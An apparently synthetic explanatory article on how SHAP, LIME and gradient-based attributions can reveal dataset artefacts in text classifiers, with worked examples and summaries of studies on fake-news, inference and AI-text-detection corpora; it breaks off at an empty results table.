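# Using SHAP and Other Per-Prediction Explanations to Find Dataset Artefacts in Text Classifiers

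## Dataset artefacts and explanations of single predictions

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, fake or real news, and human or machine writing. A classifier can score almost perfectly on its developers' chosen benchmark and still fail on texts from other sources. One common reason is a dataset artefact, a pattern that predicts the label in one corpus because of how that corpus was built, and that there is no reason to expect in another. For instance, all the fake articles may carry a photo credit, or all the human essays may come from one website. Researchers look for such artefacts with explanations of single predictions, which score how much each word or stylistic measure contributed to one decision. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

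### Training, testing and scoring

Developers build a modern text classifier from texts whose labels they already know. They keep some of these texts as a test set and give most of them to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. In a transparent model such as logistic regression, those numbers are one weight per word. The model multiplies each weight by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability, so anyone can see a word's effect from its weight. Neural networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which their developers first train on large collections of general text, have a hundred million weights or more, and no single weight gives the effect of a word.

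The usual scores come from counting two kinds of mistake. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular fake-news corpus of 21,417 Reuters articles and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma's best linear classifier labelled 7,766 held-out articles. With "fake" as the positive class, it correctly labelled 3,536 articles as fake (true positives) and 4,162 as real (true negatives). It mislabelled 24 real articles as fake (false positives) and 44 fake ones as real (false negatives).

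| Measure | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (3,536 + 4,162) / 7,766 = 0.991 |
| Precision | Share of articles called fake that are fake | 3,536 / (3,536 + 24) = 0.993 |
| Recall | Share of fake articles that the model catches | 3,536 / (3,536 + 44) = 0.988 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.990 |

Precision and recall can differ widely. On another of Verma's test sets, where only 12% of the articles were fake, a small neural network called DistilBERT labelled almost everything as fake. It therefore caught nearly every fake article (recall 0.999), but its precision was only 0.149 and its F1 was 0.26.

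### Why a test on the same corpus gives no warning

In the raw version of that corpus, the agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article real whenever it contains "(Reuters)" would be right about 99.6% of the time without checking whether any of the article's claims are true. A random split puts the tag in the training and test sets in about the same proportions, so a model that learns this rule will also score well on the test set. In-domain testing, which uses held-out texts from the training corpus, measures how well a model has learned that corpus, including its artefacts.

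Removing the tag does not fix this. No publisher in the corpus appears under both labels, so Verma argues that no score computed on it can distinguish a model that judges truth from one that recognises publishers. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.26 when the training and test articles came from different subject categories, compared with 0.9995 on validation articles from the same pool as the training data. Some of the drop came from the smaller share of fakes, but F1 was still only 0.69 when the proportions were matched.

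Performance was even worse in cross-corpus testing, which uses a corpus that other people collected in another way. Verma ran three models on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one fake and one real statement at random, the models scored the fake one higher only 54 to 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. All three were less accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

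Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Suppose a word should be uninformative, appearing equally often under two labels, but the person assembling the corpus rejects a fraction r of the texts that contain the word and have one of those labels. Among the remaining texts with the word, the share with the other label is 1/(2 − r). This share is one half if no texts are rejected and two thirds if r is one half. It does not depend on the size of the corpus, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the skewed share.

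The problem also affects AI safety tools. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that detectors of malicious prompts did markedly worse on datasets left out of their training, and that a separate classifier could nearly always identify the dataset a prompt came from.

### Kinds of artefact

Artefacts in text range from a single word to an overall writing style. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) deliberately created several kinds. They inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. BERT, trained on these reviews, predicted the star rating correctly 63.4% of the time when the test reviews followed the same pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the reviews so that higher ratings went with formal prose and lower ones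 with casual prose. The cue was no longer a single word, but reversing the pattern still cut accuracy from 60.8% to 41.5%.

Source names are a more natural case, and an article's text can reveal its source even without the name. Many news corpora give every article the rating of the site that published it, so a sober Daily Mail report of a lawsuit is labelled unreliable because the Daily Mail is. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained RoBERTa on such a corpus and got 96.9% accuracy with a random split. With a source-disjoint split, in which no site appears in both training and test sets, accuracy fell to an average of 80.4% over five runs, with wide variation between runs. The same study found that topic influenced predictions in a second corpus, where the words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and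 "jenner". The researchers attributed this to the celebrity stories that fact-checking sites choose to check.

Formatting and house style overlap. After Verma removed the Reuters tag and the duplicate articles, the strongest remaining signs of a real article were newswire habits such as "said" and the names of weekdays. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which are left over from web publishing. Deleting the thousand most heavily weighted words lowered F1 only from 0.981 to 0.926.

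That last result matters for anyone who hopes to find artefacts by highlighting words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that a model has learned and that would fail if the data changed slightly. They tested highlighting methods only on shortcuts made of particular words, because they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. A house style spread over a thousand words would presumably be harder to recognise.

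### The inference corpora

The classic demonstration of artefacts in text dates from 2018 and concerns natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). To build the best-known corpus, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

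In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34%, and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources.

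The workers used shortcuts to write their hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they used words like "nobody" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person isn't doing what the caption describes. To write something that followed from the caption, they generalised, replacing a dog with an "animal" and a beach with "outdoors". They added reasons and purposes to neutral hypotheses, which made them longer. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Some of these habits came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment for a sample premise about two dogs running through a field.

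The team split the test set into hypotheses that this classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best model they tried, which also read the premises, scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Part of that gap could reflect plain difficulty, but it still makes the model's overall score of 86.5% hard to trust. They also warned against just discarding the easy examples, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

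Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the artefacts worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three 2023 language models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy on those written by the models, compared with 72% on those written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

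### Correlation, use and legitimacy

Reports of artefacts often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a cue correlates with the label in the data, that the model uses the cue, and that the cue is illegitimate for the task.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent. Counting is enough to find this correlation, but it does not establish that a model trained on the corpus relies on the word. To test for reliance, Ravuru and Srivastava took ten cues that correlated with labels, edited each one out of a set of examples while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT used nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used six and was unaffected by contradiction cues that affected BERT.

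An attribution is the score that an explanation gives to one word or feature, and it is evidence only of how the model uses that word or feature. A method such as SHAP computes attributions from the model's behaviour, without consulting the corpus labels, so a high score for "never" suggests that this model relies on the word but does not show whether it should. This evidence is only as good as the method's faithfulness, which is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model relies on, whether or not the explanation looks sensible to a reader.

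Whether a cue is legitimate is a judgement about the task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious and found that very few papers apply a formal causal definition. Instead, researchers object that a cue is irrelevant to the task, that it will not generalise, that a person would not use it, or that using it does harm. All four objections could apply at once to a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

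Whether a correlation is an artefact can depend on the classifier's purpose. A film review that contains "amazing" is probably favourable, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews may as well use this correlation. They count it as spurious if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and after "not". Similarly, a "(Reuters)" tag is not an artefact for an archivist who wants to separate agency copy from other text. No calculation on the model could settle such cases, because the model and its attributions would be the same for either purpose.

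### Where the diagnostic use began

An instance-level explanation is a set of attributions for one prediction on one text. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and argued for using such explanations to catch bad models. LIME deletes words from the text at random to make thousands of variants and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a handful of words and giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients for those words are the explanation. SHAP uses a different rule to divide up a prediction.

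Their main example was a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. A count showed that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and that 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. The explanation identified the word, the count established the correlation, and ordinary knowledge of headers made it clear that the word had nothing to do with religion. Deleting the headers was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

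The cross-corpus test used 819 web pages in each class. The original classifier scored 57.3% on these pages. A second version, trained after many of the suspect words were removed by hand, scored 69.0%, although it had scored lower than the original on the newsgroup test (88.6% against 94.0%).

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning which of the two versions would do better in the real world, using 100 workers for each method of producing the explanations. Each worker saw explanations from both versions side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation. Workers were good at picking the cleaned version, and much better when an algorithm chose a varied set of documents than when the documents were chosen at random. The task was easy, though, because workers could compare the bad model with a clean one, and people don't need training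 to see that "Host" is a dubious sign of atheism.

In another experiment, workers saw explanations from the bad version only and marked words for deletion. The team then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took each worker under 11 minutes in total, accuracy on the web pages had risen, even though the workers did not know those pages existed.

The best-known experiment in the paper used photographs. The team planted a shortcut by training a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then showed ten predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Twelve students mentioned snow or the background as something the model might be using, and ten trusted the model. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations, 25 mentioned it and three trusted the model.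 No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the second look.

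## How SHAP divides a prediction among words or style features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among features using a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its joint winnings when what each player adds depends on who else is already playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his answer to machine learning. For a text classifier, the players are the features of the text, and the winnings are the model's output.

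### The Shapley value

Take a classifier that outputs the probability of "reliable news", and an article with two cues: an agency tag such as "(Reuters)" and a measured verb such as "said". Suppose the output depends on the cues like this:

| Cues present | Probability of "reliable news" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Measured verb only | 0.60 |
| Agency tag only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Adding the tag first raises the probability by 0.40, and the verb then adds 0.02. Adding the verb first raises it by 0.10, and the tag then adds 0.32. Neither order is preferable, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution across both. The tag gets (0.40 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.36 and the verb gets (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06. These add up to 0.42, the whole increase from 0.50 to 0.92.

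For a text with M features, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket on the right is what i adds to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, for example, the empty set has weight 1/3, each set containing one of the other two features has weight 1/6, and the set containing both has weight 1/3.

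Every order leads from the output with no features to the output with all of them, so the steps in each order add up to the same difference, and so do their averages:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = v(all features) − v(no features)

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The baseline is the output with no features. In the example, the tag's 0.36 is a share of the 0.42 difference between the prediction and the baseline, not of the full 0.92 prediction.

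Lundberg and Lee list two other properties. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three.

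Older methods lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two toy decision trees for a disease. The first gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough, with or without fever, so cough matters more in it. An earlier method credits each symptom with the change in expected risk at the point where the tree splits on it. For a patient with both symptoms, its score for cough drops from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second, only because the second tree splits on cough first. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

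The uniqueness result applies only to how the output is divided once v is fixed, and the analyst still has to choose v. Part of that choice is the scale. Many classifiers work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and explaining those instead of the probability gives the tag 2.12 and the verb 0.33. Both pairs of numbers are valid, but readers can't compare a score of 0.36 in one study with a score of 2.12 in another without knowing the scales.

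A single score per feature also hides how features overlap. On their own, the tag and the verb add 0.40 and 0.10, but together they add 0.42, not 0.50. SHAP takes half of the 0.08 shortfall from each, which leaves the verb with 0.06. The verb would get the same score in a model where it always adds 0.06. Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values, which list the overlap separately: 0.40 for the tag, 0.10 for the verb and −0.08 for the pair. This matters for artefacts because a model that relies on a source tag may use the rest of the article when the tag is missing but hardly use it when the tag is there.

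### What "absent" means

Most classifiers cannot take an input with missing features, so SHAP fills in absent features with substitute values, called the background. In principle, Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that the absent features might take, given the features that are present. This average is hard to estimate, so in practice they usually treat the features as independent and draw the missing values from reference data, regardless of the rest of the text.

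An older approach retrains the model for every set of features, so it measures how well a model can do without a feature rather than how much the original model uses it. When Ribeiro's team stripped the headers from the newsgroup posts, the retrained classifier switched to the names of prolific posters, so the header words might seem dispensable under this approach. SHAP keeps the model as it is and changes only its input, which makes it suitable for finding out what this particular model uses.

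To score a numerical style feature, the SHAP software library replaces its value with values of the same feature from a background dataset of other texts, using at most 100 rows by default, and averages the classifier's outputs. If an essay has two paragraphs, the score for its paragraph count therefore measures how much having two paragraphs, instead of the numbers found in the background texts, affects the output. The score depends on which background texts are used.

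A word has no such range of values. According to their documentation, SHAP's text tools replace each absent token (a word or word fragment, the unit that a language model reads) with the placeholder that many language models learned to fill in during their first training. For models without one, the tools use an ellipsis. Several absent tokens in a row may share one placeholder. The library makes only one masked version of the text for each set of tokens, so it doesn't average over other words that might have stood there.

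The baseline for a text is then the model's output on nothing but placeholders, and that need not be anywhere near neutral. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a 0.85 probability of being fake. If an article gets 0.90, all its token scores must add up to 0.05, even though the model is quite sure of its answer. (Half-masked texts also look unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on them can be odd.)

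When SHAP divides a prediction among words, it cannot give a score to a missing word. If nearly all the real articles in a training corpus carry an agency tag, for example, the model may call an article fake because it has no tag. The article has no token to receive the score, so the effect stays in the baseline, which has no tag either. In a table of features with a yes/no column for the tag, "no" can receive a score like any other value. An analyst who sees only highlighted words may find the artefact in articles that have the tag but miss it in those that do not.

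### Making the calculation affordable

The formula needs the model's output for every set of features. Twenty features can form about a million sets, and a hundred can form about 10³⁰. Three shortcuts make the calculation possible.

KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper, works with any model. It masks random sets of features, runs the model on each masked version and fits a linear model with one yes/no variable per feature, much as LIME does. The difference lies in how much each version counts in the fit. A version that keeps k of the M features has the weight

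(M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With ten features, a version that keeps one of them, or nine, has a weight of 0.1, and a version that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014, seventy times less. An almost empty text and an almost complete one come closest to isolating the effect of a single feature. The weight is infinite when k is zero or M, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the baseline and the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are then the Shapley values, provided the fit uses all the sets.

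In the news example, the fit must give 0.50 with neither cue and 0.92 with both, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.42. Coefficients of 0.36 and 0.06 fit the other two rows of the table best, with an error of 0.04 on each. With a long text, KernelSHAP can only use a sample of the sets, so its scores vary somewhat from run to run.

TreeSHAP is a much faster method for classifiers made of decision trees, and it needs no sampling. Each fork in a tree tests one feature, such as whether a text has more than six paragraphs, and each path ends in a number. When the paragraph count is absent from a set of features, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training texts that went each way. It covers all the sets in a single pass down the tree by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each end point. An ensemble such as XGBoost adds up the numbers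 from many trees, so a feature's SHAP value for the ensemble is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees.

TreeSHAP's running time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of end points per tree, D is the maximum depth and M is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP's values are exact in that they have no sampling error, but they still depend on using other training texts to stand in for the absent feature.

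No such trick works for a neural network that reads several hundred tokens, so the library uses its Partition explainer for text by default, as SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer* describes. It arranges the tokens in a hierarchy, grouping neighbours into short chunks and short chunks into longer ones until two chunks make up the whole text. It treats these two chunks as players and divides the prediction between them, as with the tag and the verb. Then it divides each chunk's share between that chunk's two parts, and so on down to single tokens.

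Game theorists know the results of such grouping as Owen values. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) gives a two-step definition: a member's Owen value is its Shapley share of its group's own Shapley value. The members' scores therefore add up to the score of the group. (A feature request on GitHub points out that with more than one level of groups the correct name is the Winter value.)

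Grouping words can change their scores even when the model and text stay the same. Suppose a text contains "getty", "images" and "video", and the model raises its probability of "fake" by 0.6 if at least one of them is present, with no further increase for the others. The ordinary Shapley value of each word is 0.2. If the hierarchy puts "getty images" in one group and "video" in another, each group gets 0.3, so "video" gets 0.3 and the other two words get 0.15 each. For linear models, the grouped and ordinary values are the same.

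The Partition explainer also works within a budget of model calls, set to 500 by default in SHAP's *_partition.py*. *ShapBPT* (2026) describes a conceptually equivalent procedure for images. The algorithm takes the chunk with the highest priority, splits it in two, and runs the model twice to measure what each part contributes, repeating until the budget runs out. In SHAP's code, the priority is the size of the chunk's effect.

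Five hundred calls are enough to split only short texts completely. On a perfectly balanced hierarchy, splitting everything takes 170 calls for 16 tokens and 43,690 for 256. When the budget runs out, the code spreads the credit left in each unsplit chunk equally over its tokens. In an explanation of a full-length news article, ten neighbouring words with the same score may therefore be a chunk that the algorithm never split, rather than ten words that matter equally. The algorithm has a good chance of finding a short, powerful cue such as a source tag, since the chunk containing it has a large effect at every level. A faint cue spread over the whole article is more likely to stay inside large chunks. Analysts can raise the budget, which takes little extra computing time for short texts.

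### Words or measures of style

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features the analyst defines, so its explanations can include only those features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". An explanation made of patches of the picture cannot show that the model relies on the tone, because the tone is a property of all the patches at once.

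Writing style is often spread across a whole text, which makes it hard to see in SHAP values for individual words. Suppose a detector has learned that machine-written essays have sentences of even length. Masking one word hardly changes that evenness. If an effect of 0.4 is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token gets 0.002. A reader would see a faint tint over the whole essay, perhaps a little stronger at some full stops and conjunctions, and would still have to guess that the detector was responding to even sentence length.

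Even a cue made of a few specific words can be hard to recognise when an explanation scores each token separately. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers of film reviews that learned to ignore most of the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The cue depends on the words appearing together and in that order, since a "3" elsewhere in the review doesn't indicate a bad film. A token-level explanation gives "3", "out" and the other tokens their own scores, so the reader has to notice that they form a rating.

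Alternatively, a classifier can be trained on measures of each text's style, such as the number of paragraphs, the average sentence length and the share of words in capitals. SHAP can then show, for example, that the paragraph count raised the log-odds of "machine-written" by 0.8. Because each measure already has a name, a person does not have to work out what pattern the scores reflect.

An explanation based on style features can include only the features that somebody chose to measure. Suppose all the human essays in a corpus end with a website's 60-word footer, and the table has no column for footers. The classifier may pick up the extra length through the word count, and SHAP will correctly show that the word count matters. An analyst could easily, and wrongly, conclude that people write longer essays. A column's name can mislead in other ways too. For example, a high paragraph count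 may reflect a writer's habits, or only how one of the source websites stored line breaks.

The two kinds of explanation also usually apply to different models. BERT has no input for paragraph count, so SHAP cannot give it a score there without a way to change only the number of paragraphs. If a tree model trained on style features relies on paragraph count, there is good reason to suspect a paragraph artefact in the corpus, but BERT may not use it even when trained on the same texts. Ravuru and Srivastava's study of inference cues found differences in cue use even between BERT and RoBERTa, which take the same words as input.

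### LIME and gradient methods

Like KernelSHAP, LIME deletes words at random and fits a linear model, but its settings are rules of thumb. For each variant, Ribeiro and colleagues first draw at random how many words to keep and then which ones. Each variant has a weight of exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls. LIME then chooses a few words and fits their coefficients by least squares. Suppose that in the news example the full article has a weight of 1, each version with one cue 0.5, and the version with neither 0.1. LIME then gives the tag 0.34 and the verb 0.04. The verb scores lower than under SHAP because the fit favours versions close to the full article, in which the tag is still there and the verb adds little. The two scores add up to 0.37, not 0.42, because the fit doesn't have to match the prediction exactly. Two runs on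 a longer text can also give different scores, because the variants are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of a neural network. The network converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the methods calculate how fast the output would change if each number changed slightly. The gradient norm combines a token's rates into one score, either by adding up their absolute values (the L1 norm) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all the tokens. The score has no sign, so it does not distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. A variant called gradient times input produces a signed score by multiplying each rate by the corresponding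 number in the embedding and adding up the products. Both methods measure the effect of slightly changing a word's embedding rather than removing the word. If the two news cues could each vary from 0 to 1, with the output changing smoothly between the values in the table, the rates at the actual article would be 0.32 for the tag and 0.02 for the verb, the same amounts that each cue adds when it comes last. When a model already gives a label a probability near 1, all the rates can be close to zero even though some word caused that high probability.

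Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the rates all the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to meet two requirements: a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone from the baseline changes the output, and two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same scores. The score for input number i is

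(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. On the two dials, the tag's rate falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.32 along the way, averaging 0.36, and the verb's falls from 0.10 to 0.02, averaging 0.06. The results equal the SHAP values in this simple case, but not in general. For a smooth model, the results always add up to the output minus the baseline output, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. A computer replaces the integral with an average over steps, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%. Choosing the baseline is harder than choosing the number of steps. For text, Bastings and colleagues list a vector of zeros, the average embedding and the embeddings of the placeholder or the unknown-word token. The points between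 the baseline and the input are blends of embeddings that correspond to no actual word.

Since the methods measure different things, they can disagree about the same word. Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to one sentence from a film review and one BERT model. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model's predictions relied on names in the reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

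### Linear models and global importance

For a linear model, the Shapley formula reduces to something that anyone can work out by hand. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Assume that the features are independent, and write μᵢ for the average of feature i in the background. While the feature is absent, it contributes wᵢμᵢ on average. When it joins any set of other features, wᵢxᵢ replaces that amount, and nothing else changes. The step is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

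φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight wᵢ times the difference between its value and its average μᵢ. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula but print the baseline as b. For the scores to add up to the prediction, the baseline has to be the average output, which is b plus the sum of all the wᵢμᵢ. Features in real text are rarely independent, and correlations between them complicate the calculation.

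Under this formula, a feature's score depends on the background data. Suppose each paragraph adds 0.3 to the log-odds of "machine-written", and an essay has five paragraphs. The paragraph count gets a score of +0.6 if the background essays average three paragraphs, and −0.6 if they average seven. The same feature of the same essay therefore counts as evidence for machine writing in one explanation and against it in the other, although both are correct about the model.

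Researchers often want to rank features over a whole corpus. For this they use global importance, usually the average of a feature's SHAP values with the signs removed. In the linear case, with the corpus as its own background, that is

global importance of feature i = |wᵢ| × average of |xᵢ − μᵢ|

or weight times spread. For a cue that is simply present (1) or absent (0), and present in a share p of the texts, the average is p. The texts with the cue lie 1 − p above it and the others lie p below, so the spread is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

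It follows that a decisive artefact can rank low if it is rare. Compare a cue with a weight of 5 that occurs in 1% of texts with a cue whose weight is 0.5 and that occurs in half of them:

| Cue | Weight | Share of texts | Score where present | Score where absent | Global importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 1% | +4.95 | −0.05 | 0.099 |
| Common | 0.5 | 50% | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

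The common cue ranks as two and a half times as important. Yet the rare cue's score of 4.95 multiplies the odds by about 141, enough to turn an even chance into 99.3%, while the common cue multiplies them by 1.28. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the rare cue practically decides the label of a hundred. A chart of the most important features might leave it out, and it would have to occur in about 2.6% of the texts to rank as high as the common cue.

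The agency tag in the fake-news corpus, by contrast, occurs in about 47% of all articles in the raw data, which gives it close to the largest spread a yes/no cue can have. Global importance works well for finding artefacts like this, which split a corpus roughly in half. For rare artefacts, such as a boilerplate line from one small website, it makes more sense to look at the largest scores on single texts, or to average a cue's scores over only the texts that contain it.

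Token explanations normally produce averages of the second kind, because a token has no score in a text where it doesn't appear. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, for example, pooled each token's scores across a set of transcripts of people describing a picture and calculated two averages. One kept the signs, to show which label the token tended to favour, and the other removed them, to show how strongly the token affected predictions. Ranking by averages like these would put the rare cue in the table far above the common one. Averages over a handful of occurrences are unreliable, though, so the researchers left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times or, on average, in fewer than five transcripts. Such a cut-off is sensible, but it will exclude some rare artefacts.

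Because SHAP values depend on each feature's spread, the same model can also rank its features differently on two corpora. Suppose a detector has a weight of 0.2 per paragraph and 0.1 per word of average sentence length. In a collection of school essays, the paragraph count is typically 1 away from its average and the sentence length 4 words away from its own, so their typical contributions are 0.2 and 0.4, and sentence length ranks first. Among blog posts, the typical distances are 5 paragraphs and 2 words, so the contributions are 1.0 and 0.2, and paragraph count ranks first.

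| Feature | Weight | Importance in essays | Importance in blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph count | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Average sentence length | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Sentence length ranks first on the essays and paragraph count ranks first on the blog posts, although the detector's weights are the same. Someone who saw only the two rankings might think they came from different detectors. When researchers train one detector on each corpus and compare the rankings, some of the difference may come from what the detectors learned, and some only from how much the texts vary. With linear models, researchers can compare the weights to see whether the detectors learned different things. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so the best an analyst can do with SHAP is to explain both models on the same texts against the same background.

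If the training corpus is kept as the background for a new corpus, the problem remains because the scores also include the difference between the two corpora's averages. If the training texts have five paragraphs on average and every text in the new corpus has exactly twelve, the paragraph count has a global importance of 0.2 × (12 − 5) = 1.4, higher than anything in the table. Against the new corpus's own background, its importance is zero. Both figures are correct, since the first measures how far the paragraph count pushes the new texts towards "machine-written" and the second measures how much it helps tell those texts apart.

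## What SHAP showed in detectors of AI-written text

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP rankings between two corpora of human and machine writing. They trained detectors on measures of style, tested them on texts from other collections, and used SHAP to find out why the scores fell. They concluded that the detectors had learned what machine-written text looks like in one corpus rather than in general. That is probably right for the detectors they built, but they rest much of the argument on the SHAP rankings, which are weaker evidence for it than a narrower finding about line breaks.

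### Two corpora and 38 measures of style

The first corpus, PAN CLEF, comes from a 2025 competition and covers essays, news and fiction. Many of its human texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and others come from collections whose authors deliberately disguised their style. The machine texts come from GPT-4o and competitors' own models, with some effort to evade detection.

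The second corpus, COLING, comes from another 2025 competition and is about 26 times larger. Its human texts come from Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow and other sources, and its machine texts come from many models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3.1. COLING's texts are much shorter than PAN's, with human texts averaging 260 words compared with 695 in PAN. About 62% of the texts in each training set are machine-written.

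The team turned each text into 38 numbers. Some measure length, such as word, sentence and paragraph counts, and others measure vocabulary, grammar, readability or tone. Two of these matter most for what follows. The compression ratio is a text's size after gzip compression divided by its original size, so repetitive texts score low. Part-of-speech diversity measures how evenly a text's words are spread over nouns, verbs, adjectives and other word classes.

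For each corpus, an automatic procedure then dropped the least useful measures one at a time until 30 were left. The team trained four classifiers on these measures: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and XGBoost. The last two are collections of decision trees.

### Scores at home and elsewhere

On PAN, the SVM reached an F1 of 97.34 out of 100, compared with 90.40 for the competition's word-based baseline. Pudasaini and colleagues place their detector second, behind the winner, a fine-tuned language model that scored 98.90. This placing is only approximate, because the competition ranked its entrants on a separate test set. The SVM's error rates correspond exactly to 77 of the 1,277 human texts and 47 of the 2,312 machine texts in PAN's published validation set, which suggests that it was tested there instead. Still, 30 simple measures clearly separate the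 two classes in this corpus.

The scores fell sharply when the PAN detectors met COLING:

| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
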